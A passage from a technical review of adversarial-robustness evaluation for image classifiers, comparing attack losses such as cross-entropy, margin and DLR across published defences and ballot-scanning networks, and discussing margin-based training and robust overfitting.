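In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) kept cross-entropy but multiplied the logits by ten while computing the attack. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under 20-step PGD at ε = 0.031. The middle column comes from the papers that introduced the methods.

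| Training method | Original logits | Logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 46.73% | 52.61% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 46.79% | 68.63% |
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% |

GAIRAT went from seven points ahead of ordinary adversarial training to almost three points behind. The same change in scale weakened the attack on the other two networks, so no single scale suits every network.

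Hitaj and colleagues say that the larger scale restores vanished gradients, as in Croce and Hein's rescaling experiment. But that experiment restored the gradients by dividing the logits, and multiplying them has the opposite effect. A likelier explanation is that larger logits make the cross-entropy gradient point in almost the same direction as the margin loss gradient. If so, the GAIRAT result is indirect evidence for the margin. Hitaj and colleagues planned to test DLR but had not yet done so.

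### Logit pairing: a failure of the search settings

In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) trained networks to give similar logits to an image and its adversarial version. They reported that this raised ImageNet accuracy under PGD from 1.5% to 27.9%. They also proposed two methods that need less computation: clean logit pairing, which compares pairs of unaltered images, and logit squeezing, which penalises large logits.

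In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) trained their own logit-pairing models and attacked them with better-tuned PGD. Their MNIST results, at ε = 76.5 on the 0 to 255 scale, show how much the attack settings mattered.

| Training method | 40 steps of 2.55, one start | 200 steps of 50, one start | 200 steps of 50, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
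| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

On CIFAR-10, at ε = 16/255, the accuracy of logit squeezing fell from 27.0% to 1.7%. Plots of the cross-entropy around individual images showed many local maxima, and on some images only a few of the 10,000 starts reached a cross-entropy high enough to guarantee a misclassification.

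Mosbach and colleagues produced these drops by changing the step size, the number of steps and the number of starts, not by using a margin. They did not test whether another score would have found the same images sooner. Adversarial logit pairing itself was more robust on MNIST, where it kept 88.9% accuracy even without adversarial training. On Tiny ImageNet, the accuracy of a model released by Kannan and colleagues fell from 31.8% to 3.6%.

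### Ballot-reading models

Many American polling places scan paper ballots, and the scanner must determine whether each bubble has been filled in. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of network for this two-class task, with no defence against attacks. An attacker who controls the printing could add faint noise to a blank bubble so that the classifier counts it as a vote.

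They attacked 500 filled and 500 blank bubbles with APGD, first on cross-entropy and then on the numerator of DLR. They dropped DLR's denominator because it requires a third class and the task has only two, which leaves the plain margin loss. The table gives robust accuracy at three values of ε.

| Network and training images | Loss | 8/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, clear bubbles only | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
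| | Margin | 100% | 50.0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, with borderline marks | Cross-entropy | 30.4% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| | Margin | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-16, with borderline marks | Cross-entropy | 100% | 0% | 45.3% |
| | Margin | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The last column shows the failure without a second attack. At ε = 255/255 every pixel can take any value, so the attacker could replace a filled bubble with a blank one. An accuracy above zero therefore proves that the search failed. VGG-16's accuracy also rises between 64/255 and 255/255, which proves the same thing because the larger perturbation set contains every image in the smaller one. Mahmood and colleagues traced these failures to rounding errors in the cross-entropy gradient.

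Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, repeated the exercise with newly trained models and more realistic borderline marks, such as ticks and pen rests. At ε = 255/255, APGD on cross-entropy reduced five of the six models they list to 0% accuracy. The sixth, the vision transformer CaiT, kept 1.7%, or 17 images in 1,000, even after extensive tuning, so they switched to the margin loss for all their attacks.

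After the switch, CaiT's accuracy fell to 0% at 255/255, but it was 98.3% at 4/255, 50.1% at 8/255 and still 49.2% at 64/255. Kamal and colleagues note that models often classify every altered image as a mark, whether it was originally a blank or a mark, which gives an accuracy of 50%. If that happened here, the attack that creates false votes had already succeeded on nearly every blank at 8/255.

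They report no cross-entropy results at these smaller distances, so the benefit of switching losses there is unknown. In the 2025 study, the two losses always gave results within 0.2 points of each other on CaiT. With two classes, only rounding or different settings can make APGD behave differently on the two losses. The ballot studies are evidence that the margin is numerically safer, but they don't test the choice between rival classes.

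### Imbalanced gradients: when the margin misleads

If one of the margin loss's two terms is much steeper than the other, the search follows the steeper one, even when the gentler one leads to a misclassification. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a classifier that has one input and two classes. The attacker starts at 0 and may move up to 2 in either direction. These numbers are invented to match the paper's example.

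| Position | True class's logit | Rival's logit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.2 | 2.5 | −0.3 |
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | +1.0 |
| +2 | 1.2 | 0.4 | +0.8 |

Suppose that, near the start, a step to the right lowers the true class's logit at a rate of 1.0 and the rival's at 0.5. The margin shrinks to the right, so a search that minimises the margin goes right and ends at a correctly classified input. A search that only raised the rival's logit would go left and find the misclassified input.

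To test whether this happens in real networks, Ma and colleagues ran 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10 with the full margin and with each of its terms alone. The full margin worked best against ordinary adversarial training. Against adversarial interpolation, feature scattering, sensible adversarial training and bilateral adversarial training, raising the rival's logit alone beat the full margin. Both attacks used the same steps, so the true class's term was evidently steering the search away from adversarial examples.

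One cause is label smoothing, which trains a network to spread some probability evenly over the wrong classes. This tends to flatten the wrong classes' logits and leave them with small gradients. Ma and colleagues trained the same architecture with and without it:

| Training | PGD | Margin decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| The same with label smoothing | 10.86% | 0.00% |
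| Adversarial training | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| The same with label smoothing | 51.15% | 44.54% |

Label smoothing appeared to add almost six points to adversarial training, but the stronger attack found no gain at all.

### Margin decomposition

Margin decomposition, the stronger attack in that table, uses one term of the margin at a time before combining them. In a 100-step run, the first 20 steps either raise the rival's logit or lower the true class's, alternating between restarts. The remaining 80 steps follow the full margin. In each stage, the step size starts at 2ε and shrinks to zero. In the one-input example, a first stage that raises the rival's logit moves the search left, where following the full margin can then succeed. The probability margin attack of Xie and colleagues uses the same procedure with probabilities instead of logits.

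The table gives robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 for the six of 17 defences on which margin decomposition beat the best earlier untargeted attack by more than two points.

| Defence | PGD | Margin loss | DLR | Margin decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05% | 73.12% | 52.87% | 45.07% |
| Feature scattering | 69.35% | 69.56% | 51.82% | 42.16% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.61% | 60.68% | 50.54% | 39.91% |
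| Bilateral adversarial training | 61.20% | 61.50% | 46.36% | 39.39% |
| Max-margin adversarial training | 47.96% | 48.10% | 46.39% | 43.82% |
| JARN-AT1 | 19.36% | 50.15% | 20.57% | 17.32% |

On the first four defences, replacing cross-entropy with the plain margin gained nothing. The two scores gave accuracies within 0.3 points of each other, which would have reassured a tester who tried both, but these accuracies were more than 20 points too high. On JARN-AT1, which makes a network's input gradients resemble natural images, the margin attack did 31 points worse than cross-entropy. DLR, which is also built from logit differences, did almost as well as cross-entropy there, so the margin attack's settings may be partly responsible.

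DLR probably succeeded on the first four because of its denominator. When the wrong classes have nearly equal logits, DLR's gradient puts little weight on the true-class logit, which dominates the plain margin. For example, with logits of 5.0 for the true class and 1.0 and 0.9 for the other two, 98% of DLR's downward push falls on the third class and only 2% on the true class.

Attacking each rival class separately does not reliably solve the problem either. Adversarial interpolation kept 66.30% accuracy under an attack using the plain targeted margin, but only 37.53% under targeted DLR and 37.54% under a targeted form of margin decomposition. Part of that gap may come from the plain attack's small fixed step, since large early steps also help against imbalanced gradients. But the minimum-margin attack of Gao and colleagues uses the same unscaled margin, so testers should not rely on it alone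 for a network trained with label smoothing.

Decomposing the margin adds little once an attack uses DLR to target rival classes separately. On 13 of the 17 networks, the targeted forms of DLR and margin decomposition differed by at most 0.06 points. The largest difference was 1.52 points, on bilateral adversarial training. On every network, the full AutoAttack came within 0.40 points of an ensemble built around margin decomposition.

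### Hidden and randomised gradients

All of these scores depend on the network's gradient. If that gradient is misleading, a better combination of logits can only partly compensate. One CIFAR-10 defence, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the others to zero, so the logits jump as the image changes. Its inventors reported 52.4% robust accuracy at ε = 0.031. Croce and Hein measured 39.99% with APGD on cross-entropy and 32.34% with targeted DLR. FAB did not break any images. Square, which needs no gradients, lowered accuracy to 20.44%. With more queries and restarts, it lowered accuracy to 8.0% on 500 images.

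Gradient-free attacks do not always correct inflated robustness estimates. On JARN without the added adversarial training, Square left 71.43% accuracy, while targeted DLR left 0.53%. The four defences with strongly imbalanced gradients also withstood SPSA, which estimates gradients by sampling the network's outputs. When Ma and colleagues kept SPSA's search method but replaced its loss with the two-stage losses of margin decomposition, its success rate against adversarial interpolation rose from 24.8% to 40.3%.

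For randomised defences, the remedy is to average the gradient over several passes. ME-Net, for example, randomly deletes pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. The ME-Net paper reported 52.8% robust accuracy for the adversarially trained version. Croce and Hein averaged the gradients and measured 30.1% with cross-entropy and 31.9% with DLR. They suggest that cross-entropy is the stronger attack here because it keeps lowering the confidence in the true class, and a network that is barely wrong on one pass may be right on the next.

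Where a known operation blocks the gradient, the remedy is a substitute gradient, as with MeanSparse.

### How common such failures are

Reports of broken defences show that failures occur but not how often, because researchers re-test defences that look suspicious and rarely publish attacks that produce no new result.

Croce and Hein's survey is the closest we have to a count of how often cross-entropy misled. On seven of their 25 deterministic CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255, cross-entropy left accuracy more than 10 points higher than targeted DLR did. On 16, the gap was less than four points. The seven networks came from five papers, and the survey covered only defences with a shared model or usable code, so the 28% share is not an estimate for defences in general. Xie and colleagues' later tests generally found smaller gaps, but they have the opposite bias because those networks had already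 done well under AutoAttack.

Individual cases are also weak evidence about causes, because a re-evaluation often changes several things at once. For example, margin decomposition beat PGD, but it used a different loss, took larger steps and switched objectives halfway through. The experiments with single terms and with label smoothing are more informative than the headline drops, because each changed only one thing.

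### Practical checks

Each failure left a sign that a tester can look for in a new network.

| Check | Warning sign | Where it would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Let every pixel take any value | Accuracy stays above zero, or rises as ε grows | Ballot-reading networks |
| Multiply and divide the logits by 10 and 100 before computing cross-entropy | Accuracy falls at some other scale | GAIRAT, Atzmon and colleagues |
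| Try larger steps, more steps and more starts | Accuracy keeps falling | Logit squeezing |
| Raise the strongest rival's logit alone | This beats the full margin | Feature scattering, adversarial interpolation |
| Run a search without gradients | It beats the gradient attacks | k-winners-take-all |
| Classify the same altered image several times | The prediction changes | ME-Net |

A network that passes one check still needs the others. The four defences with strongly imbalanced gradients fell to 0% accuracy when every pixel could take any value. On 1,000 images, 100 restarts of 400 steps lowered the accuracy of adversarial interpolation only from 72.48% to 70.70%. Both results looked like signs of a sound evaluation, but margin decomposition would have lowered the accuracy of adversarial interpolation to about 45%.

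For a deterministic network, the tester should count an image as broken if any of these attacks breaks it. For a randomised one, the tester should average over repeated passes, because a single wrong prediction may be due to chance.

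## Correlation and training studies: what the size of the margin tells

Robust accuracy depends only on whether each margin is positive or negative. The size of the margin would also matter if it indicated how easily an attacker could make a network misclassify an image, or if networks learned more from images with very negative margins. Researchers have examined the first possibility by correlating margins with other measures of robustness, and the second by training networks on minimum-margin examples.

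### Margin consistency

In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) asked whether one pass through a network, without any attack, can reveal which images are vulnerable. They compared two margins for each unaltered image. The input margin is the size of the smallest change that would alter the network's prediction. The logit margin is the largest logit minus the second largest, which equals m when the prediction is correct. A network is margin-consistent if both margins rank all images in the same order, from the closest to the decision boundary to the furthest.

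They prove that a network has this property exactly when, for every ε, some threshold on the logit margin separates the vulnerable images from the robust ones. If the input and logit margins rank the images in the same order, the threshold is the logit margin of the vulnerable image with the largest input margin. Every other vulnerable image falls at or below it, and every robust image falls above it. If the two margins rank a pair of images differently, only one of the pair is vulnerable when ε equals the smaller of their input margins, but any threshold that flags that image also flags the other.

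Real networks have the property only approximately, so Ngnawé and colleagues measure it with Kendall's τ, the share of image pairs that the two quantities put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.75 means that the two quantities order about 87.5% of pairs the same way. Ngnawé and colleagues tested 32 adversarially trained networks and used FAB to estimate the input margins.

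| Networks | Kendall's τ | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 CIFAR-10 networks | 0.68 to 0.82 | 93.0% to 97.9% | 13% to 33% |
| 13 CIFAR-100 networks | 0.74 to 0.85 | 94.4% to 98.0% | 12% to 30% |
| Ding and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 67.5% | 83% |
| Xu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 0.43 | 83.3% | 83% |

AUROC is the probability that a random vulnerable image has a smaller logit margin than a random robust one, so guessing would give 50%. The last column gives the share of robust images that a threshold wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the vulnerable ones at ε = 8/255. On most networks, the logit margin ranks images well by vulnerability, but a threshold that catches most vulnerable images also flags some robust ones.

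The two exceptions were trained with methods designed to enlarge the input margin directly. That might weaken the link between the input margin and the logit margin, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because another network by Ding and colleagues, trained for Euclidean distances, reached a τ of 0.66. Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small network to predict the input margins of the two exceptions from the features in each classifier's second-to-last layer. This raised τ from 0.28 to 0.57 and from 0.43 to 0.62, so the features contained information about distance that was missing from the logit margin.

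The last layer of these classifiers is linear, which partly explains the usual correlation. In feature space, the distance to the boundary between two classes is the difference of their logits divided by a constant for that pair. Those constants were similar enough that using the exact distance instead of the logit margin changed τ by at most 0.04. The rest of the explanation may be that, near an image, the network stretches all distances towards the boundary by roughly the same factor, but this is a hypothesis.

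Ngnawé and colleagues also used the logit margin to estimate robust accuracy with less computation. They attack a few hundred random images, find the margin threshold that best reproduces the result, and count how many of the 10,000 test images are correctly classified with a logit margin above it. With 300 images, the average error was below two percentage points for most networks. The method saves less computation than this suggests, because attacking 300 random images and reporting the result directly would typically miss by only about 2.3 points when the true robust accuracy is near 50%.

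All these results concern unaltered images. They do not show whether an adversarial example with a more negative margin exposes a worse weakness. The logit margin also does not reliably detect images that an attacker has already altered, because the attacker can continue past the boundary until the wrong class leads by several logits. The gap between the top two classes is then large enough to make the image look safe.

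### Comparing margins between networks

A large logit margin on one network can indicate less robustness than a small margin on another. Among the CIFAR-10 networks that Ngnawé and colleagues tested, the margin threshold that caught 95% of the vulnerable images at ε = 8/255 ranged from 1.20 to 11.04. A margin of 5 would be well above the lowest threshold but well below the highest. The network with the highest threshold was also less robust than the one with the lowest, with 36.91% robust accuracy against 51.06%.

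Different training methods produce logits on different scales, and a larger scale enlarges every margin without making the network more robust. The scale doesn't change how images within a network rank by margin, so margin consistency can hold on networks with very different scales.

The fast minimum-norm attack avoids this problem by dividing the margin by the size of its gradient to estimate distance. Multiplying the cat image's logits by ten would multiply both the margin and the size of its gradient by ten, so the estimated distance would stay the same. The estimate still cannot predict how far the margin will fall once the search is no longer close to the image.

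### Predicting which networks collapse under a longer attack

In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a normalised margin to detect tests that ran too few attack steps. They studied 42 pretrained image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features. They kept each encoder fixed and trained a linear classifier on top of it for ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They attacked 994 images with both 10 and 200 steps of PGD, allowing a change of up to 0.25 in Euclidean distance.

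Some encoders looked robust only because the attack was short. One vision transformer, ViT-B/16, kept 60.1% of its correct classifications after a 10-step attack but only 8.4% after a 200-step attack. Another, DINO ViT-S/16, lost only 2.0 points between the two attacks. The long attacks took about 19 times as much computing time, so it would help to know in advance which encoders need them.

Huang and colleagues record how the margin over the strongest rival falls during the short attack. Their unit is the largest fall that the gradient at the original image predicts within the permitted distance. In that unit,

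margin after the attack = slack + shortfall − 1 − drift.

Slack is the margin before the attack, shortfall is the predicted drop minus the drop from a single full-size gradient step, and drift is the further drop that the iterative attack achieves beyond that step. All three are measured in units of the predicted drop. Suppose an image has a margin of 3.0 logits and the gradient predicts a drop of 2.0, so one unit is 2.0 logits. One step lowers the margin by 1.2 logits, and ten smaller steps lower it by 2.2. The slack is then 1.5, the shortfall 0.4 and the drift 0.5. The remaining margin is 0.8 logits, or 0.4 units. The image survives the short attack, but the size of the drift suggests that a longer search might lower the margin further.

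The table gives the Spearman rank correlation between several measurements from the 10-step attack and collapse, which is the number of points an encoder lost when the attack grew to 200 steps. Each encoder's margin measurements are medians over its correctly classified images.

| Measurement | Correlation with collapse |
|---|---|
| Drift, with the rival fixed at the start | +0.811 |
| Drift, with the strongest rival at each point (the margin m) | +0.797 |
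| The same further drop in raw logits | +0.580 |
| The same further drop divided by the original margin | +0.488 |
| Slack | −0.020 |
| Share of images that survived | −0.006 |

The extra fall in the margin under several steps, compared with one, predicted the collapse, and the choice of unit made a large difference. The margin before the attack did not predict it, even after normalisation. In a closer look at six encoders, the images with high drift were those where the search gained most by leaving its initial direction. A single gradient describes the surroundings of such images poorly, so a longer search has more room to improve on the first step.

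If a tester could run the long attack on only 11 of the 42 encoders, choosing those with the highest drift would find 11 of the 17 that lost at least 20 points. Choosing those with the best survival rates would find only five of the 17. Many of the 42 encoders are related, so the correlation is less certain than it would be with 42 independent ones. When Huang and colleagues resampled whole families of encoders, the 95% interval ran from 0.42 to 0.95. A separate set of 11 encoders gave a correlation of 0.88.

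Most of these encoders had no adversarial training, and the permitted changes were very small. Huang and colleagues also tested four adversarially trained encoders, none of which lost any accuracy between 10 and 200 steps. There was no collapse to predict, so the study does not show that drift is useful for the networks and distances used in most robustness tests.

Slack still matters for surviving an attack, even though it did not predict collapse. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the Swin-B encoder in two ways and measured how many more images it got right after a 50-step attack. An existing method that makes the network more linear near each image reduced median drift by 1.02 units but also cut slack by 0.60, and survival rose by 7.5 points. Their own objective reduced drift by only 0.54 and left slack unchanged, and survival rose by 25.7 points.

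### Averages over many images

Robust accuracy depends on the sign of each image's margin, which an average can hide. Suppose an attack leaves four images with margins of +1 each on one network, and +5, +1, −1 and −1 on another. The average margin is +1 on both, but the first network has 100% robust accuracy and the second 50%.

Durgule reports a possible case of this with cross-entropy. The study trained two copies of a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of greyscale images of clothing. One was trained on PGD examples with ε = 0.1 and the other on PGD examples with ε = 0.2. During a 20-step attack with ε = 0.1, the average cross-entropy rose to 0.388 on one network and 0.440 on the other, a difference of only 0.052. The robust accuracies were as follows.

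| Network | Attack with ε = 0.1 | Attack with ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with ε = 0.1 | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Trained with ε = 0.2 | 75.26% | 68.24% |

Durgule contrasts the similar losses with the gap of almost 60 points in the last column. But the losses were measured at ε = 0.1, where the accuracies differ by only 2.28 points, and only on images that the networks classified correctly before the attack. After the attack, the first network still classified about 85% of those images correctly, and the second 89%. Similar average losses therefore went with fairly similar accuracies at the same ε, and the large gap mainly shows that a result at one distance does not carry over to twice that distance. The study did not record margins, and an average margin at ε = 0.1 could just as easily have given no sign of the failure at the larger distance.

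### Training on minimum-margin examples

Correlations cannot show whether low-margin examples are more useful to a defender. Gao and colleagues tested this by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with examples from different attacks. The network always minimised cross-entropy on those examples, so the training runs differed only in how the examples were chosen.

| Attack that produced the training images | Accuracy under 20-step PGD | Accuracy under targeted AutoAttack |
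|---|---|---|
| PGD on cross-entropy | 51.14% | 46.12% |
| PGD on the untargeted margin (CW) | 51.47% | 45.26% |
| MM3, 10 fixed steps per rival | 54.96% | 46.39% |
| MM3, 20 fixed steps per rival | 55.24% | 46.73% |
| MM3, 20 self-adjusting steps per rival | 55.04% | 47.09% |

The best MM3 network beats the PGD network by 3.90 points under PGD but by only 0.97 under targeted AutoAttack. Targeted AutoAttack is the stronger test and so the better measure of robustness, which means about three quarters of the gain under PGD was resistance to PGD in particular. Gao and colleagues call the improvement significant, but they report one result per method, and differences between training runs could account for part of a one-point gain.

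The margin itself may explain only part of that one-point lead. With 10 fixed steps, MM3 training led PGD training by 0.27 points, or 27 test images, although MM3 could take up to 30 steps because it attacked three rival classes. The longer search added another 0.34 points, and the self-adjusting steps added 0.36. Gao and colleagues did not train a network on PGD examples with either of those improvements, so it is unclear whether cross-entropy would have gained as much from them. MM3 training also takes about twice as long as PGD training.

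The network trained on the untargeted margin was less robust than the one trained with PGD, so lowering the margin during training is not enough by itself. Attacking several rival classes separately may matter more, as it did in the comparisons of attacks.

### Does margin training prevent robust overfitting?

During adversarial training, a network's robust accuracy on test images often peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then falls, even as it keeps rising on the training images. This is called robust overfitting. The usual remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the checkpoint that did best on a separate set of images.

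Robey and colleagues blame this decline on using cross-entropy to choose the training images. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with BETA examples and with three standard methods, and tested the best and the last checkpoint of each. No attack was always the strongest. On the last PGD checkpoint, for example, accuracy was 42.62% under APGD and 39.45% under 40-step PGD. The table therefore gives the lowest accuracy under any of their five attacks.

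| Training method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71% | 43.64% | 39.45% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.64% | 43.34% | 40.97% |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.80% | 44.81% | 41.12% |
| BETA, 5 steps per rival | 87.02% | 41.44% | 41.02% |
| BETA, 10 steps per rival | 85.37% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 steps per rival | 82.11% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

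The standard methods lost between 2.4 and 4.2 points by the end of training, while the BETA networks lost at most 0.4. The decline almost disappeared with BETA at all three attack lengths, so the result is unlikely to be due to a lucky run.

The advantage is much smaller if the tester keeps the best checkpoint of each network. With 10 steps, BETA beat PGD by 0.68 points and classified more unaltered images correctly, but MART was slightly more robust than either. With 20 steps, BETA beat MART by 0.46 points. BETA attacks each of nine rival classes separately, so this took 180 steps per image, compared with 10 for MART. Early stopping avoids most of the damage from robust overfitting with a fraction of that computation.

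The experiment also does not show that cross-entropy causes the decline. BETA training changes the score, attacks every rival class separately and uses far more steps, and any of these might prevent overfitting. Robey and colleagues gave PGD at most 20 steps per image in their comparisons, while even the shortest BETA attack took 45. Training with a multi-target attack on cross-entropy, with the same number of steps, would isolate the effect of the score. Robey and colleagues also did not run AutoAttack on the trained networks, so the true robust accuracies could be lower and the small differences between the best checkpoints could change.

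### The case for milder examples

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) argue in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* that a network should not train on the examples that are most adversarial. An attack that continues after the network first misclassifies a cat image can push the image deep into the region where the network correctly places dogs. The network then has to label the altered image "cat" and the real dogs in the same region "dog", and it may become less accurate on both.

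They propose friendly adversarial training, which looks for a misclassified image with the lowest loss instead of the highest. To qualify, the loss for the true class must exceed the loss for the predicted class by at least a small constant ρ. With cross-entropy, this condition is

−log p_y + log p_s = z_s − z_y = −m ≥ ρ,

where s is the predicted class. The method therefore also relies on the margin, but as a threshold to pass instead of a quantity to minimise. An image that is wrong by ρ logits qualifies, and there is no benefit in making it wrong by ten.

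In practice, the method runs PGD on cross-entropy and stops it early. A setting τ (unrelated to Kendall's τ) fixes how many more steps the attack takes after the network's first mistake. If PGD has 10 steps and the network first misclassifies the image after step 4, the attack stops there with τ = 0 and after step 6 with τ = 2. If the network never makes a mistake, the attack uses all 10 steps. The examples become harder as training proceeds because a more robust network withstands more steps. Stopping early also saves computation, whereas the MM and BETA attacks require more.

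Zhang and colleagues support the method with an upper bound on the robust error that uses the friendly examples. Such a bound can work because even a narrow mistake counts as a full error. The bound is tighter than one based on the highest loss, but this does not guarantee that training will produce a better network. The bound also assumes a perfect search, which early-stopped PGD only approximates.

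The evidence that strong examples mix up the classes is mostly visual. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network on two CIFAR-10 classes and plotted the output of one of its later layers in two dimensions. The classes overlapped heavily for images from 20-step PGD and much less when the attack stopped at the first mistake. They report that training with early-stopped attacks gives higher accuracy on unaltered images than ordinary adversarial training, and competitive robust accuracy. In the GAIRAT comparison, the two methods have nearly equal accuracy under 20-step PGD, which fits the claim about robust accuracy, but PGD on cross-entropy is too weak a test to settle it. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) cites the method's good balance between the two accuracies as a reason for selecting it as a defence, which is a sign of its reputation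 but adds no new measurement.

The BETA results offer some indirect support for Zhang and colleagues. As the attack grew from 5 to 20 steps per rival, making the training examples stronger, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 87.02% to 82.11% while robust accuracy rose from 41.44% to 45.27%. However, the 10-step BETA network did better than the PGD network on both measures, so training on more adversarial examples does not always lower accuracy on unaltered images.

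Neither Gao and colleagues nor Robey and colleagues trained a network on friendly examples for comparison. Gao and colleagues also do not report their trained networks' accuracy on unaltered images, where friendly training should have its advantage. A fair test would be to train the same network on friendly, PGD and minimum-margin examples with equal computing time, repeat each run several times, and measure accuracy on unaltered images and under AutoAttack.
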